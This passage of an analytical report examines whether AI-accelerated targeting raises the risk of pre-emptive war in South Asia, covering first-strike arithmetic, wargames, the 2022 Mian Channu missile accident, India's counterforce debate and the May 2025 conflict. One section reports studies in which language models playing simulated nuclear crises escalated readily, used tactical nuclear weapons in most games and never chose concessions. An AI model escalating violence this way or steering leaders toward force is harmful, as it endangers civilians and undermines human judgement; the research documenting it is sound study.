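| 20 points | strikes without any suspicion | 11% | 36% |

When striking first gives a 10-point advantage and war destroys a tenth of the stakes, neither state wants to attack a rival it trusts. But either will strike if it sees a chance of just over 5 per cent that the other will attack, and each knows this about the other. If Belmark's crews fuel their missiles as a precaution and Arland's suspicion rises from 3 to 6 per cent, Arland attacks. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, Arland would not attack in response to the same precaution, because its suspicion would have to reach 43 per cent.

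Governments have very rarely gone to war pre-emptively. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) classes only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Pre-emptive and preventive wars together make up between about a fifth and a third of major wars, depending on how they are classified.

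Reiter's explanation is that striking first harms a state politically. Israel's experience supports him. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli commanders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and the chief of staff asked for permission to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared that the United States would not help Israel if it started the war. In 1967, her predecessor's government had judged the gains from surprise large enough to accept that risk. Faster targeting would have made a first strike in 1973 more effective, but it would not have reduced the risk of losing American help.

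Van Evera argues that first-strike advantages, real or imagined, are dangerous mainly because a state that hopes to surprise its enemy hides its forces and intentions. In October 1950, China moved its troops into Korea at night and concealed them in the mountains, so the American commanders heading for the Chinese border did not see the army that might have persuaded them to stop. Reiter's count would miss such a war if it began for other reasons, and it also leaves out crises in which leaders nearly struck first but held back. His list contains no war between two nuclear powers, so it is only an indirect guide to what India and Pakistan might do.

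*Disrupting Deterrence*, a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, found that individual technologies usually enable failures of deterrence rather than cause them. It found that the danger is greatest where several technologies together aggravate an existing source of conflict. Faster targeting is probably similar, in that it will rarely give a government a reason to strike but may remove a reason to wait.

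### Targeting time, flight time and decision time

Discussions of AI and war often treat any time saved as pressure on leaders, without distinguishing between three durations. Targeting time runs from the first sighting of a target to the order to fire at it, flight time runs from launch to impact, and decision time is how long leaders have to decide.

AI shortens targeting time directly, but it does not make missiles fly faster, and its effect on decision time varies. Decision time can shrink even when missiles fly barely faster, as with hypersonic glide weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that these weapons are barely faster than older intercontinental missiles. They manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later. The article estimates that this cuts a government's decision time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less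 than ten.

Suppose a missile from Belmark takes ten minutes to reach Arland. Radar needs two minutes to detect it, officers need four to work out what it is, briefing the prime minister takes one, and a reply order takes two to reach the launchers. That leaves the prime minister one minute to decide. If software cuts the analysis and the transmission of the order to one minute each, the prime minister has five minutes to decide.

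In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that automation in warning systems can give leaders more time in a crisis by processing information quickly and passing on orders reliably. They also warn that poorly designed systems are hard for their operators to understand and can encourage automation bias.

The prime minister gains those four minutes only if the staff pass them on, and an army can instead spend the time on more targets. South Asian Voices, the online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, cites reports that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to check each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The software proposed targets so quickly that checking them became the slow part, and personnel shortened the checks to keep up.

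A rival's faster targeting shortens decision time in three situations. The first is when it removes a warning that leaders used to rely on. If Arland's staff needed a week to plan a large strike, Belmark's spies had a week to notice, but if planning takes an afternoon, they may notice nothing. Losing this warning matters less for large campaigns, since aircraft carriers still take weeks to arrive, as they did before the war with Iran.

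Leaders also have less time to decide if they think an enemy will soon find their weapons. A government that can retaliate after an attack can wait for the first missile to land before deciding, but one that expects to lose its launchers within the hour cannot. If those launchers carry nuclear warheads, it is under pressure to use them before losing them. Horowitz and colleagues recall Schelling's test of a stable balance, which was that neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

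Finally, speed can shift decisions from political leaders to military officers. *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary by the analyst Sahar Khan for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, says that commanders in a fast exchange across the India–Pakistan border might have only seconds to verify a threat. The decision would then fall to an air-defence officer rather than the prime minister. If the officer shoots down an aircraft, the prime minister has to deal with a crisis in which the other side believes it has been attacked.

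Better information can also reduce the pressure to strike first. If Arland can watch Belmark's launchers continuously and see that they have no fuel, it does not have to assume the worst when a radar shows something odd. Satellites that make a first strike more effective may therefore also make it seem less urgent. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the watched side believes that the watcher wants only reassurance, and it has little reason to believe that.

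Haste also narrows the options. According to AI Frontiers, leaders tend to fix on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days, and later discussion eliminated them. Kennedy kept the Soviet missiles secret from the public for about a week while his advisers argued. Software that gives a president ten strike plans in an hour does not give advisers a week to debate them, though it might show sooner why some of the plans are bad.

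### What players do in wargames

Nobody can run experiments on real nuclear crises, so researchers put people, and more recently language models, into invented ones.

In a RAND wargame published in 2020, both sides had AI and autonomous weapons, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show they were serious, players also changed how freely their systems could act. RAND warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible and suggest rules that navies and air forces should test, but it cannot show how often real leaders would lose control this way.

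Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments on British members of parliament and the public. As Payne (2026) summarises their finding in *AI Arms and Influence*, nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader might therefore shorten his own decision time on purpose to frighten a rival. The surveys are weak evidence about whether a leader would do this, though, because the respondents did not face the risk of a machine launching by mistake.

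CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of Green State, which was defending an ally against Purple State, a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly split them into two groups. One group knew how advanced Purple's AI was compared with Green's and the other did not, but their briefings were otherwise identical. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent each round, whatever Green did.

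In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Players who knew about Purple's AI did not differ significantly from those who didn't in how forceful their choices were overall. The informed players chose the mildest signals ten times and the uninformed players four times, and the uninformed players favoured moderately forceful moves to test their rival. In the third round, Purple struck airfields, warning radars and satellites, and the groups' responses differed significantly. The informed players launched limited strikes, while the uninformed players hit harder with conventional weapons and some argued for "escalating to de-escalate". Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

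CSIS has limited evidence for its conclusion that AI is not inherently prone to escalation. Its game had about 15 players in each group, so it could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation. The players also talked among themselves, so their answers were not independent. The positive result deserves some weight because it emerged despite the small groups, but the organisers ran many comparisons, and one could have been significant by chance.

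The game also did not test reciprocal fear. Purple attacked however restrained the players were, so they could not learn whether restraint would have kept the peace. Both groups had the same time to think, so the game did not compare shorter and longer decision times. It did test ignorance of a rival's AI, and the result fits the earlier point that software is hard to inspect. Officers who cannot tell how good the other side's system is may prefer to destroy weapons they can see. Uninformed players were more likely than informed players to target Purple's weapons to reduce its ability to retaliate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

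All these players were experienced and knew they were in a game. Horowitz and Kahn studied trust in AI with a much larger sample, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. But most of those adults would never advise a president. Real leaders fall between the two groups, since they have authority and staff but often know little about the software.

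### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three language models play 21 nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played two leaders modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither model had won outright by then, the one holding more territory won.

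The deadline changed how GPT-5.2 played. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. With one, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range battlefield weapons, in every game. Across all models, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. After a nuclear-level move, the other side stepped back only a quarter of the time.

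All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne had built in random accidents that sometimes escalated a nuclear move beyond what the model intended. In one of its final moves, GPT-5.2 chose limited strikes on military targets, which it described as "controlled", but the accident turned them into attacks on cities.

The rules explain part of this aggression. The side that chose the more violent action usually gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a cautious model was likely to lose. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told each model that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In effect, the prompt set f close to its maximum and presented an attack as certain, so a player who believed it had no reason to wait. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect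 of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline came with a different scenario.

A model with a 12-turn deadline had as long to consider each move as one with 40 turns. The deadline meant that a loss would soon be final, so the experiment resembles a closing window more than a shortage of decision time. Its most useful lesson for preventive war may be that a player can look peaceful until it is told that time is running out.

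These games can show what advice software might give a prime minister, but not what a prime minister would do, because models do not feel fear or lose elections. Payne cites two earlier studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran the same US–China crisis scenario with models and with national security experts, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

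AI Frontiers objects that the premise is unrealistic, since no political leader would give up the most important decision of his life to a machine. Leaders could still come to depend on machines in less dramatic ways, and Erskine and Miller (2026) identify two in *Computer says, "war"*. An automated defence could respond to an incident in a way that starts a war, or a decision-support system could recommend force to people who think it has reasoned the matter through. The second seems more likely in a cabinet room, because a recommendation can influence ministers even if they keep the authority to decide. Ministers with five minutes and one firm recommendation may accept it because they have no time to produce another.

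### The missile that landed at Mian Channu

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged a wall and other property near the town of Mian Channu. According to the Pakistani military, it flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 44 seconds over Pakistan, and came down 124 kilometres inside the border.

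| Date and time (Pakistan) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:43 | Pakistani radar picks up a fast object near Sirsa in northern India, at first heading for an Indian firing range |
| about 18:46 | The object has turned north-west and crosses the border |
| 18:50 | It hits the ground near Mian Channu |
| 10 March, evening | Pakistan's military spokesman shows journalists the flight path, calls the object probably a missile and asks India to explain |
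| 11 March | India says a technical malfunction during routine maintenance led to an accidental firing, and expresses deep regret |
| 23 August | India dismisses three air force officers for departing from standard procedures |

Pakistan's air force therefore knew within minutes where the missile had come from and where it had landed, but not why India had fired it. India did not admit responsibility for two days. Bloomberg News reported that India had not used the hotline between the two armies to warn Pakistan. A 2005 agreement requires each country to notify the other before testing ballistic missiles, but it does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

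No Pakistani leader could have made a considered decision in the 3 minutes and 44 seconds between the missile crossing the border and its impact, but none had to. One missile could not have destroyed Pakistan's ability to retaliate, so its leaders risked very little by waiting. After the missile landed, they had hours, and then days, to decide.

Accounts of how close Pakistan came to firing back are incomplete. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Pakistani military had prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. Prime Minister Imran Khan said a few days later that Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. Neither account includes who made the decision or what evidence persuaded them.

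The physical evidence suggested an accident, since an attack was unlikely to consist of one missile with no warhead, aimed at nothing important. The political situation also helped. The two armies had mostly observed a ceasefire along the line dividing Kashmir since February 2021, and there was no crisis in progress. Khan was also occupied at home, where the opposition had filed a motion to remove him the day before.

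Those circumstances affect how a staff should read a radar track. Suppose a lone missile would appear in 4 per cent of real attacks and 90 per cent of accidental launches. In a quiet week, when the staff think an attack is as likely as an accident, a lone missile means about a 4 per cent chance of attack. In a crisis, when they think an attack is a hundred times likelier than an accident, it means about an 82 per cent chance. That is above every threshold in the table of suspicions, while 4 per cent is below all of them except where surprise is so valuable that a state would strike anyway. If the BrahMos had strayed in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing missiles at Pakistan, it would have looked like part of the attack.

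Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not mean to do, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed the other side's red line. The missile was fired by accident, and the incident did not escalate. A Pakistani reply would have been deliberate, and India might have seen it as an unprovoked attack because it believed it had only made a mistake.

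Better software could have helped Pakistan by quickly showing that the missile was alone and not approaching a nuclear site. Software that automatically recommended a proportionate reply could have done harm, because Pakistan did not know India's intention and radar could not detect it. For this reason Khan, writing for APLN, proposes that both armies adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences and set up a dedicated channel for drone incidents. South Asian Voices suggests using the existing hotlines to clarify targeting errors quickly. With a working hotline in March 2022, India could have told Pakistan within minutes that the launch was a mistake, instead of taking two days. Any new channel will depend on officers being willing to report an embarrassing mistake to an enemy before their own government has decided how to explain it.

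## Whether faster targeting threatens South Asian nuclear arsenals

Pakistan could safely wait in March 2022 because one missile could not disarm it. To disarm Pakistan, India would have to destroy nearly every weapon that could hit an Indian city, and do it before Pakistan's leaders could order a reply. Indian forces would need to find each launcher, distinguish it from a decoy and hit it before it drove away. If faster targeting made this possible, an Indian government might think it could fight Pakistan with little risk of nuclear retaliation.

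### Fifty launchers

Suppose Pakistan has 50 launchers and India has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others. On average, 2.5 launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If India's chance against each launcher rises to 99 per cent, its chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, India would need a 99.8 per cent chance against each.

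Even a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher is hard to reach, because India must find the launcher, identify it and strike it in time, and the warhead must work. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the combined chance is only 81 per cent, and about nine launchers would survive.

These sums assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. But cloud over a whole province, or a type of decoy that Indian analysts had never seen, would spoil many attacks at once. Suppose India's chance of destroying each launcher is 99 per cent on nine days out of ten and 59 per cent on the tenth. The average chance is still 95 per cent, and on average 2.5 launchers still survive. But the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 8 per cent to about 54 per cent, and on the bad day about 20 launchers survive. Assuming independence therefore understates both the chance of complete success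 and the scale of a failure, and planners could not be sure beforehand which kind of day they had chosen.

Even a strike with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would leave at least one intact about 40 per cent of the time, which a cabinet would find alarming. In the earlier example of Arland and Belmark, a 7 per cent risk of nuclear war was enough to cancel the motive created by a 20-point shift in power.

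Missile defence can improve the attacker's odds. If each launcher had one missile and interceptors stopped four out of five surviving missiles, a launcher that India had a 95 per cent chance of destroying would have only a 1 per cent chance of landing a warhead. The chance that no missile got through would rise from 8 to 60 per cent. Pakistan could therefore see Indian interceptors as part of a first strike, even if India considers them purely defensive.

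The real forces have more than 50 launchers. The table gives January 2026 estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute.

| | Pakistan | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 170 | 190 | 620 |
| Land-based missile launchers | 126 | 88 | 775 |
| Aircraft with a nuclear role | 36 | 48 | 20 |
| Submarine missile tubes in service | none | 16 | 72 |
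| Warheads possibly deployed with their launchers | none | 12 | 34 |

Thirty-four of Pakistan's launchers fire missiles with a range of 200 kilometres or less, which threaten Indian troops more than Indian cities. That leaves 92 launchers and the aircraft. If India had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of those 92 launchers, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all. If its chance against each were 99 per cent, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of destroying them all.

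### India's counterforce debate

In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Clary and Narang argue that India is developing the means to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons. They trace this interest to India's long frustration with Pakistan. In 2008, gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai, and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, decided against a military response because he feared it could lead to nuclear war. In 2011, Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile.

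India's doctrine threatens massive retaliation even if Pakistan uses only a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. Many people doubt that an Indian leader would kill millions of civilians in response. A smaller reply would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities. Some Indian officials are therefore attracted to the idea of destroying Pakistan's long-range weapons and then using India's stronger conventional forces freely.

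Some of the evidence comes from statements by serving and former Indian officials. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in 2016 that there was a "gray area" about striking first if an enemy's launch was certain and imminent. He also wrote that Pakistani use of battlefield nuclear weapons would free India to carry out "a comprehensive first strike". The same year the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, said of India's no-first-use pledge, "why should I bind myself?", though he said he was speaking for himself. B. S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, wrote in 2019 that India needed to be able to track and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in any weather.

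The rest of the evidence is what India has bought and built. In 2003 its best imaging satellite could make out objects about six metres across. By 2018 its best could make out objects of 65 centimetres, and India had drones that could fly 1,000 kilometres, up from 300. It was also working on missile defence and building more accurate missiles, some of them stored in sealed canisters, probably with the warheads already attached. Former officers told Clary and Narang that India could fire part of its force within minutes.

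Clary and Narang doubt that a disarming strike would work. Destroying 90 per cent of Pakistan's longer-range weapons might leave five missiles, more than India's defences could reliably stop. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The crews thought they had destroyed about 80, but they probably destroyed none. Pakistan's aircraft are also hard to destroy once they leave their usual bases. Using two warheads on each of the air force's 11 main bases, and one on each other runway that its bombers might use, would take 89 of the 130 to 140 warheads India had at the time.

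Rajesh Rajagopalan, a professor at Jawaharlal Nehru University, finds the evidence of a new strategy unconvincing. *India and Counterforce* (2020), Carnegie India's summary of his debate with Clary and Narang, reports his objections that most of the officials they quote had retired and that India's arsenal is too small for a counterforce first strike. Other objections in the debate were that capabilities do not prove intentions and that talk of counterforce might be a bluff to frighten Pakistan. ORF, a Delhi think tank, also published an argument that striking first would achieve neither India's wartime aims nor deterrence.

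Shankar (2019), in *Article Review 127*, accepts much of the technical evidence but questions what it shows about motive. People who want to change a doctrine tend to speak up more than people who are content with it, so three prominent critics may not represent official opinion. India's weapons scientists may also have pursued accurate missiles without much political direction, as Narang himself argued in 2013. Clary and Narang anticipate this argument, responding that a poor country would be unlikely to keep paying for such systems without a strategic purpose, but governments often waste money on weapons.

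Later developments support parts of both cases. India tested an Agni-V missile with several independently aimed warheads in 2024, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that each of its eight Agni-V launchers may now carry three. India has also received S-400 air-defence systems from Russia, which Clary and Narang had expected to strengthen its missile defence. But Kristensen and Korda think India's recent investment in longer-range missiles is mainly about China. The warhead numbers also still support Rajagopalan's case. Using two nuclear warheads against each of 50 launchers would take 100 of India's 190, leaving 90 to deter China, which has 620.

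India could escape that limit by using conventional missiles. One retired commander of its nuclear forces argued in 2014 that they would be enough. Clary and Narang disagreed, partly because of the number of missiles needed and partly because Indian intelligence was too imprecise. A nuclear explosion can destroy a launcher whose location is known only roughly, but a conventional missile has to hit it or land very close. If AI made the location precise, India could attack Pakistan's nuclear forces without breaking its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. An Indian cabinet would be less reluctant to order a conventional attack, even though Pakistan would have just as much reason to retaliate.

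### What AI adds to the search

AI helps most by shortening the delay between seeing a launcher and hitting it. Suppose an Indian satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. If staff take 50 minutes to study the image and order a strike, and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If software cuts the staff work to one minute, the circle shrinks to about 170 square kilometres. A warhead of the size India tested in 1998 could still destroy vehicles in only a small part of that smaller circle.

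Pakistan's launchers mostly keep to roads, which narrows the search. But to hit one reliably, India would have to watch it until its own missile landed, which depends more on sensors than on software. A drone with radar that detects moving vehicles could follow a launcher out of its storage site, but in a crisis the drone would have to survive Pakistan's fighters and Chinese-made anti-aircraft missiles.

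AI could contribute more in peacetime, by learning how Pakistan normally operates its missile forces. When Clary and Narang wrote, one company's 150 small satellites already photographed most places every day, sharply enough to show whether the support vehicles had left a mobile missile base. Software can compare each base with its usual appearance and flag changes. India would then learn quickly that launchers had moved out, though not where they had gone.

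India has already tried something similar against conventional forces. South Asian Voices reports an Indian officer's claim that an AI system used in the May 2025 conflict was 94 per cent accurate. The system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records of Pakistani army units, including their radio emissions and movements. The figure probably measures something easier than destroying a nuclear launcher, such as how often the system labelled a target correctly. Even if it were the chance of destroying each launcher, an attack on 50 of them would leave three on average. Pakistan can also break the patterns in the system's records by changing its routes and radio habits or putting out decoys.

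Pakistan is more exposed before its launchers disperse. Kristensen and Korda think it stores its warheads apart from its missiles. Until crews collect the warheads, India would need to hit a number of fixed sites rather than track mobile launchers. Some of those sites are underground, and India may not know how many warheads each holds, if any. Clary and Narang point out that India might use many of its own warheads on empty tunnels. But analysts can study fixed sites for years, and a crisis would give India a reason to strike before Pakistan moved the warheads out.

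### Whether Pakistan needs to believe it

Pakistan may prepare for an attack that India would never dare to make. If India has an 8 per cent chance of destroying every Pakistani launcher, its prime minister faces a 92 per cent chance that at least one survives to fire, while Pakistan's generals face an 8 per cent chance of losing their whole force. Neither government could comfortably accept its risk. Clary and Narang write that Pakistan must react to the "mere possibility" of an Indian counterforce option because the survival of its deterrent is at stake.

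In 2018 Adil Sultan, an air commodore in the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, wrote that India's nuclear expansion would force its adversaries to take "remedial measures". Pakistan's actions since then look more cautious than frightened. In 2018 outside experts estimated that Pakistan had 140 to 150 warheads, and Clary and Narang cited forecasts of as many as 250 by 2025. Kristensen and Korda put the total at 170 in January 2026, the same as a year earlier. India's total rose from 130–140 to 190 between 2018 and 2026.

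Pakistan has also been slow to field the weapons it designed to survive an attack or get past Indian defences. It tested the Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads, in 2017 and did not test it successfully again until 2023. Kristensen and Korda think it was probably not in service in January 2026. They expect the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile also first tested in 2017, to enter service around 2027. Pakistan is also thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles, which a government expecting a surprise disarming attack at any moment would be unlikely to do. These are outside estimates of a secret programme, but they suggest that Pakistan fears a disarming strike in a crisis and does not expect one in peacetime.

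In a crisis, that fear would push Pakistan to disperse early. Crews would have to take warheads out of storage, fit them to missiles and drive them into the countryside. Aircraft would scatter to some of the 35 or more runways long enough for them. Indian officers watching by satellite might take this for preparation to fire. Canisters now let India ready some of its weapons with little visible movement, so Pakistan would get less warning and have reason to move sooner. Launchers on public roads are also more exposed to accidents and to militants who might want to steal a warhead.

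Pakistan might also delegate the authority to fire. ORF, in an article about India's nuclear options in 2030, judges that at some point in a crisis Pakistan would probably let officers in the field decide when to launch its short-range weapons. Otherwise an Indian strike on headquarters could leave the weapons useless. But each additional officer able to fire might do so by mistake. If Pakistan gave that authority to 24 officers, and each had a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one did would be about 21 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the risk grows with the number of officers, just as the chance that at least one launcher survives an attack grows with the number of launchers.

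Pakistan's most dangerous response is to threaten to use nuclear weapons early, because India would have to take the threat seriously. If Pakistan expected a disarming strike after it fired one battlefield weapon, it would have a reason to fire its long-range missiles too, before it lost them. Indian leaders who understood this would have a reason to attack first. Schelling described the same problem with a householder and a burglar, both armed, who each have a reason to shoot because the other might shoot first. Better Indian targeting software could increase this danger even if it would fail in practice, since Pakistan's decision depends on what its generals think the software can do.

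### Conventional strikes that look nuclear

India could also threaten Pakistan's nuclear forces without meaning to. Many of the aircraft and missiles that carry nuclear warheads can carry conventional ones too, and some headquarters, radars and communications serve both kinds of force. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (International Security, 2018) describes how attacks on command systems could start a nuclear war that neither side intended.

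Kristensen and Korda describe two problems with entanglement. A state that attacks a dual-use missile base in a conventional war may seem to be attacking its enemy's nuclear force. A state under attack from a dual-use missile cannot tell whether the missile's warhead is nuclear until it lands. Bases that house both nuclear and conventional weapons pose a similar risk, because a bomb meant for one kind may destroy the other.

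Pakistan's geography makes this worse. The headquarters of its army, navy and air force, its joint staff and the Strategic Plans Division are all within 150 kilometres of the Indian border. Its submarines will have the same problem once they carry nuclear cruise missiles. India attacked Pakistani ports in the 1971 war and would have good conventional reasons to do so again, but sinking submarines in port could also destroy part of Pakistan's nuclear deterrent.

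Faster targeting would increase the number of such mistakes. South Asian Voices warns that rocket, artillery and missile systems can look alike to sensors. Suppose Indian forces strike 300 vehicles that their software has labelled as ordinary rocket launchers, and 6 per cent of the labels are wrong. That makes 18 errors, and if one in ten of the mislabelled vehicles is a nuclear-capable launcher, India has hit about two. Pakistan's commanders might see these losses as accidents of war if they were spread over several months, but if they happened in three days, the commanders could take them for the start of a disarming campaign, especially if India had also bombed a radar or a communications centre.

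Entanglement does not always lead to escalation. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that outside analysts think have nuclear roles, including Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Kristensen and Korda conclude that both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional. The strikes were limited and ended within days, so Pakistan did not have to decide how much it could lose before its ability to retaliate was in doubt.

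### India and China

India's position towards China resembles Pakistan's towards India in some respects. China has more than three times as many warheads as India, and its force is growing. India has 32 launchers for missiles with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres, the ones that can comfortably reach Beijing or Shanghai. Its submarines do not yet carry operational missiles that could do so. If China had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of those 32 launchers, it would have a 19 per cent chance of destroying them all, rising to 72 per cent if the chance for each were 99 per cent. With equally good targeting, India's longest-range force would therefore be easier for China to destroy than Pakistan's would be for India. China could also aim two warheads at every launcher and still have more than 550 left.

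Little is public about how far AI would help China do this. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, from the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institute, lists Chinese work on AI for managing warships, language models that evaluate threats, and autonomous drones for surveillance and attack. None of this work shows that China can follow a truck through the Indian countryside. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* finds that China and India have both published little about their nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear-armed states mainly use AI for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, rather than to choose targets or advise leaders in a crisis.

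India's window of vulnerability comes mostly from unfinished submarines and missiles. India commissioned its third nuclear-armed submarine in April 2026 and expects a fourth in 2027. Kristensen and Korda expect the K-4, a submarine missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, to enter service that year. Once India's submarines can hide at sea with missiles that reach eastern China, faster targeting of its land-based weapons will matter much less.

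China has little reason to attack before the K-4 arrives. Clary and Narang judge the risk of even a conventional war between the two countries to be low, and China, like India, has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. One surviving Indian missile could destroy a Chinese city. China also expects to stay stronger than India after the K-4 arrives, so it faces no decline that an early attack could prevent. India has even less reason to attack preventively, because China's forces are far too large for it to destroy and India's own deterrent will improve if it waits.

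India can close its window of vulnerability by building more weapons, but those it builds against China also alarm Pakistan. South Asian Voices (2026) calls this link a "strategic chain". Almost any Indian missile that can reach China can also hit Pakistan. India has tested the Agni-III on a steep path that brought it down after 1,500 kilometres, far enough to reach virtually every target in Pakistan. The eight Agni-V launchers could send 24 warheads at either country. Indian ministers can say that these weapons are for China, but nothing would stop a later government from aiming them at Pakistan. The missile now in service on India's submarines has a range of about 700 kilometres, so until the K-4 is ready, the submarines can hit cities in Pakistan from Indian waters but no large city in China.

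## The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with artillery, aircraft, drones and missiles, and India hit air bases across Pakistan. India's army says it used AI to find targets, so the conflict is close to a direct test of whether fast targeting tempts a state to attack a nuclear-armed rival.

### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in a meadow near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. Witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. A little-known group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan. Pakistan denied any part in the attack, said it had been staged to incriminate Pakistan, and asked for a neutral inquiry, which India refused. On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's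 rivers between the two countries. Pakistan replied that diverting the water would be an act of war.

The table follows Christopher Clary's account of the fighting in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), and the hours of the first strikes come from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Clary and Narang had earlier argued that India was developing counterforce options. Times are in Indian Standard Time.

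| When | What happened | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, 1:05–1:30 am | India strikes nine sites that it links to militant groups | India says it killed over 100 terrorists; Pakistan says 40 civilians died |
| 7 May, within hours | Pakistan shoots down Indian aircraft | Pakistan claims six; Clary finds evidence for up to four |
| Nights of 7–8 and 8–9 May | Pakistan sends drones over northern and western India; India attacks Pakistani radars with drones | Pakistan denied sending drones until the final night |
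| 10 May, about 3 am | India strikes Nur Khan air base near the capital, and about ten other sites before the day is out | Which side escalated first that night |
| 10 May, 8 am | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons | By 11 am the defence minister says no meeting was scheduled |
| 10 May, 3:30 pm | The two armies agree a ceasefire by telephone | President Trump says the United States mediated; India says the talks were bilateral |

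On the first night India did not attack Pakistan's forces or their air defences, which showed restraint but exposed Indian aircraft. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists four lost Indian jets, each of a different type. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Sindoor was India's name for the campaign), thinks the wreckage supports a count of at least two. An Indian defence attaché later blamed the losses on political limits on what the air force could attack, though senior commanders denied that politicians had interfered. From 8 May India also attacked Pakistan's air defences.

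The order of events on the last night matters because each government says it was replying to the other. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate", in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. But shortly after midnight, almost three hours before that attack, Indian defences appear to have shot down a Pakistani ballistic missile near Sirsa, 130 kilometres inside India. At 2:15 am Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles and that all of them had landed in India. No evidence for this has emerged. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of an Indian one. The attack on Nur Khan began about 45 minutes after the announcement, so if Pakistan did fear an Indian attack, one was close.

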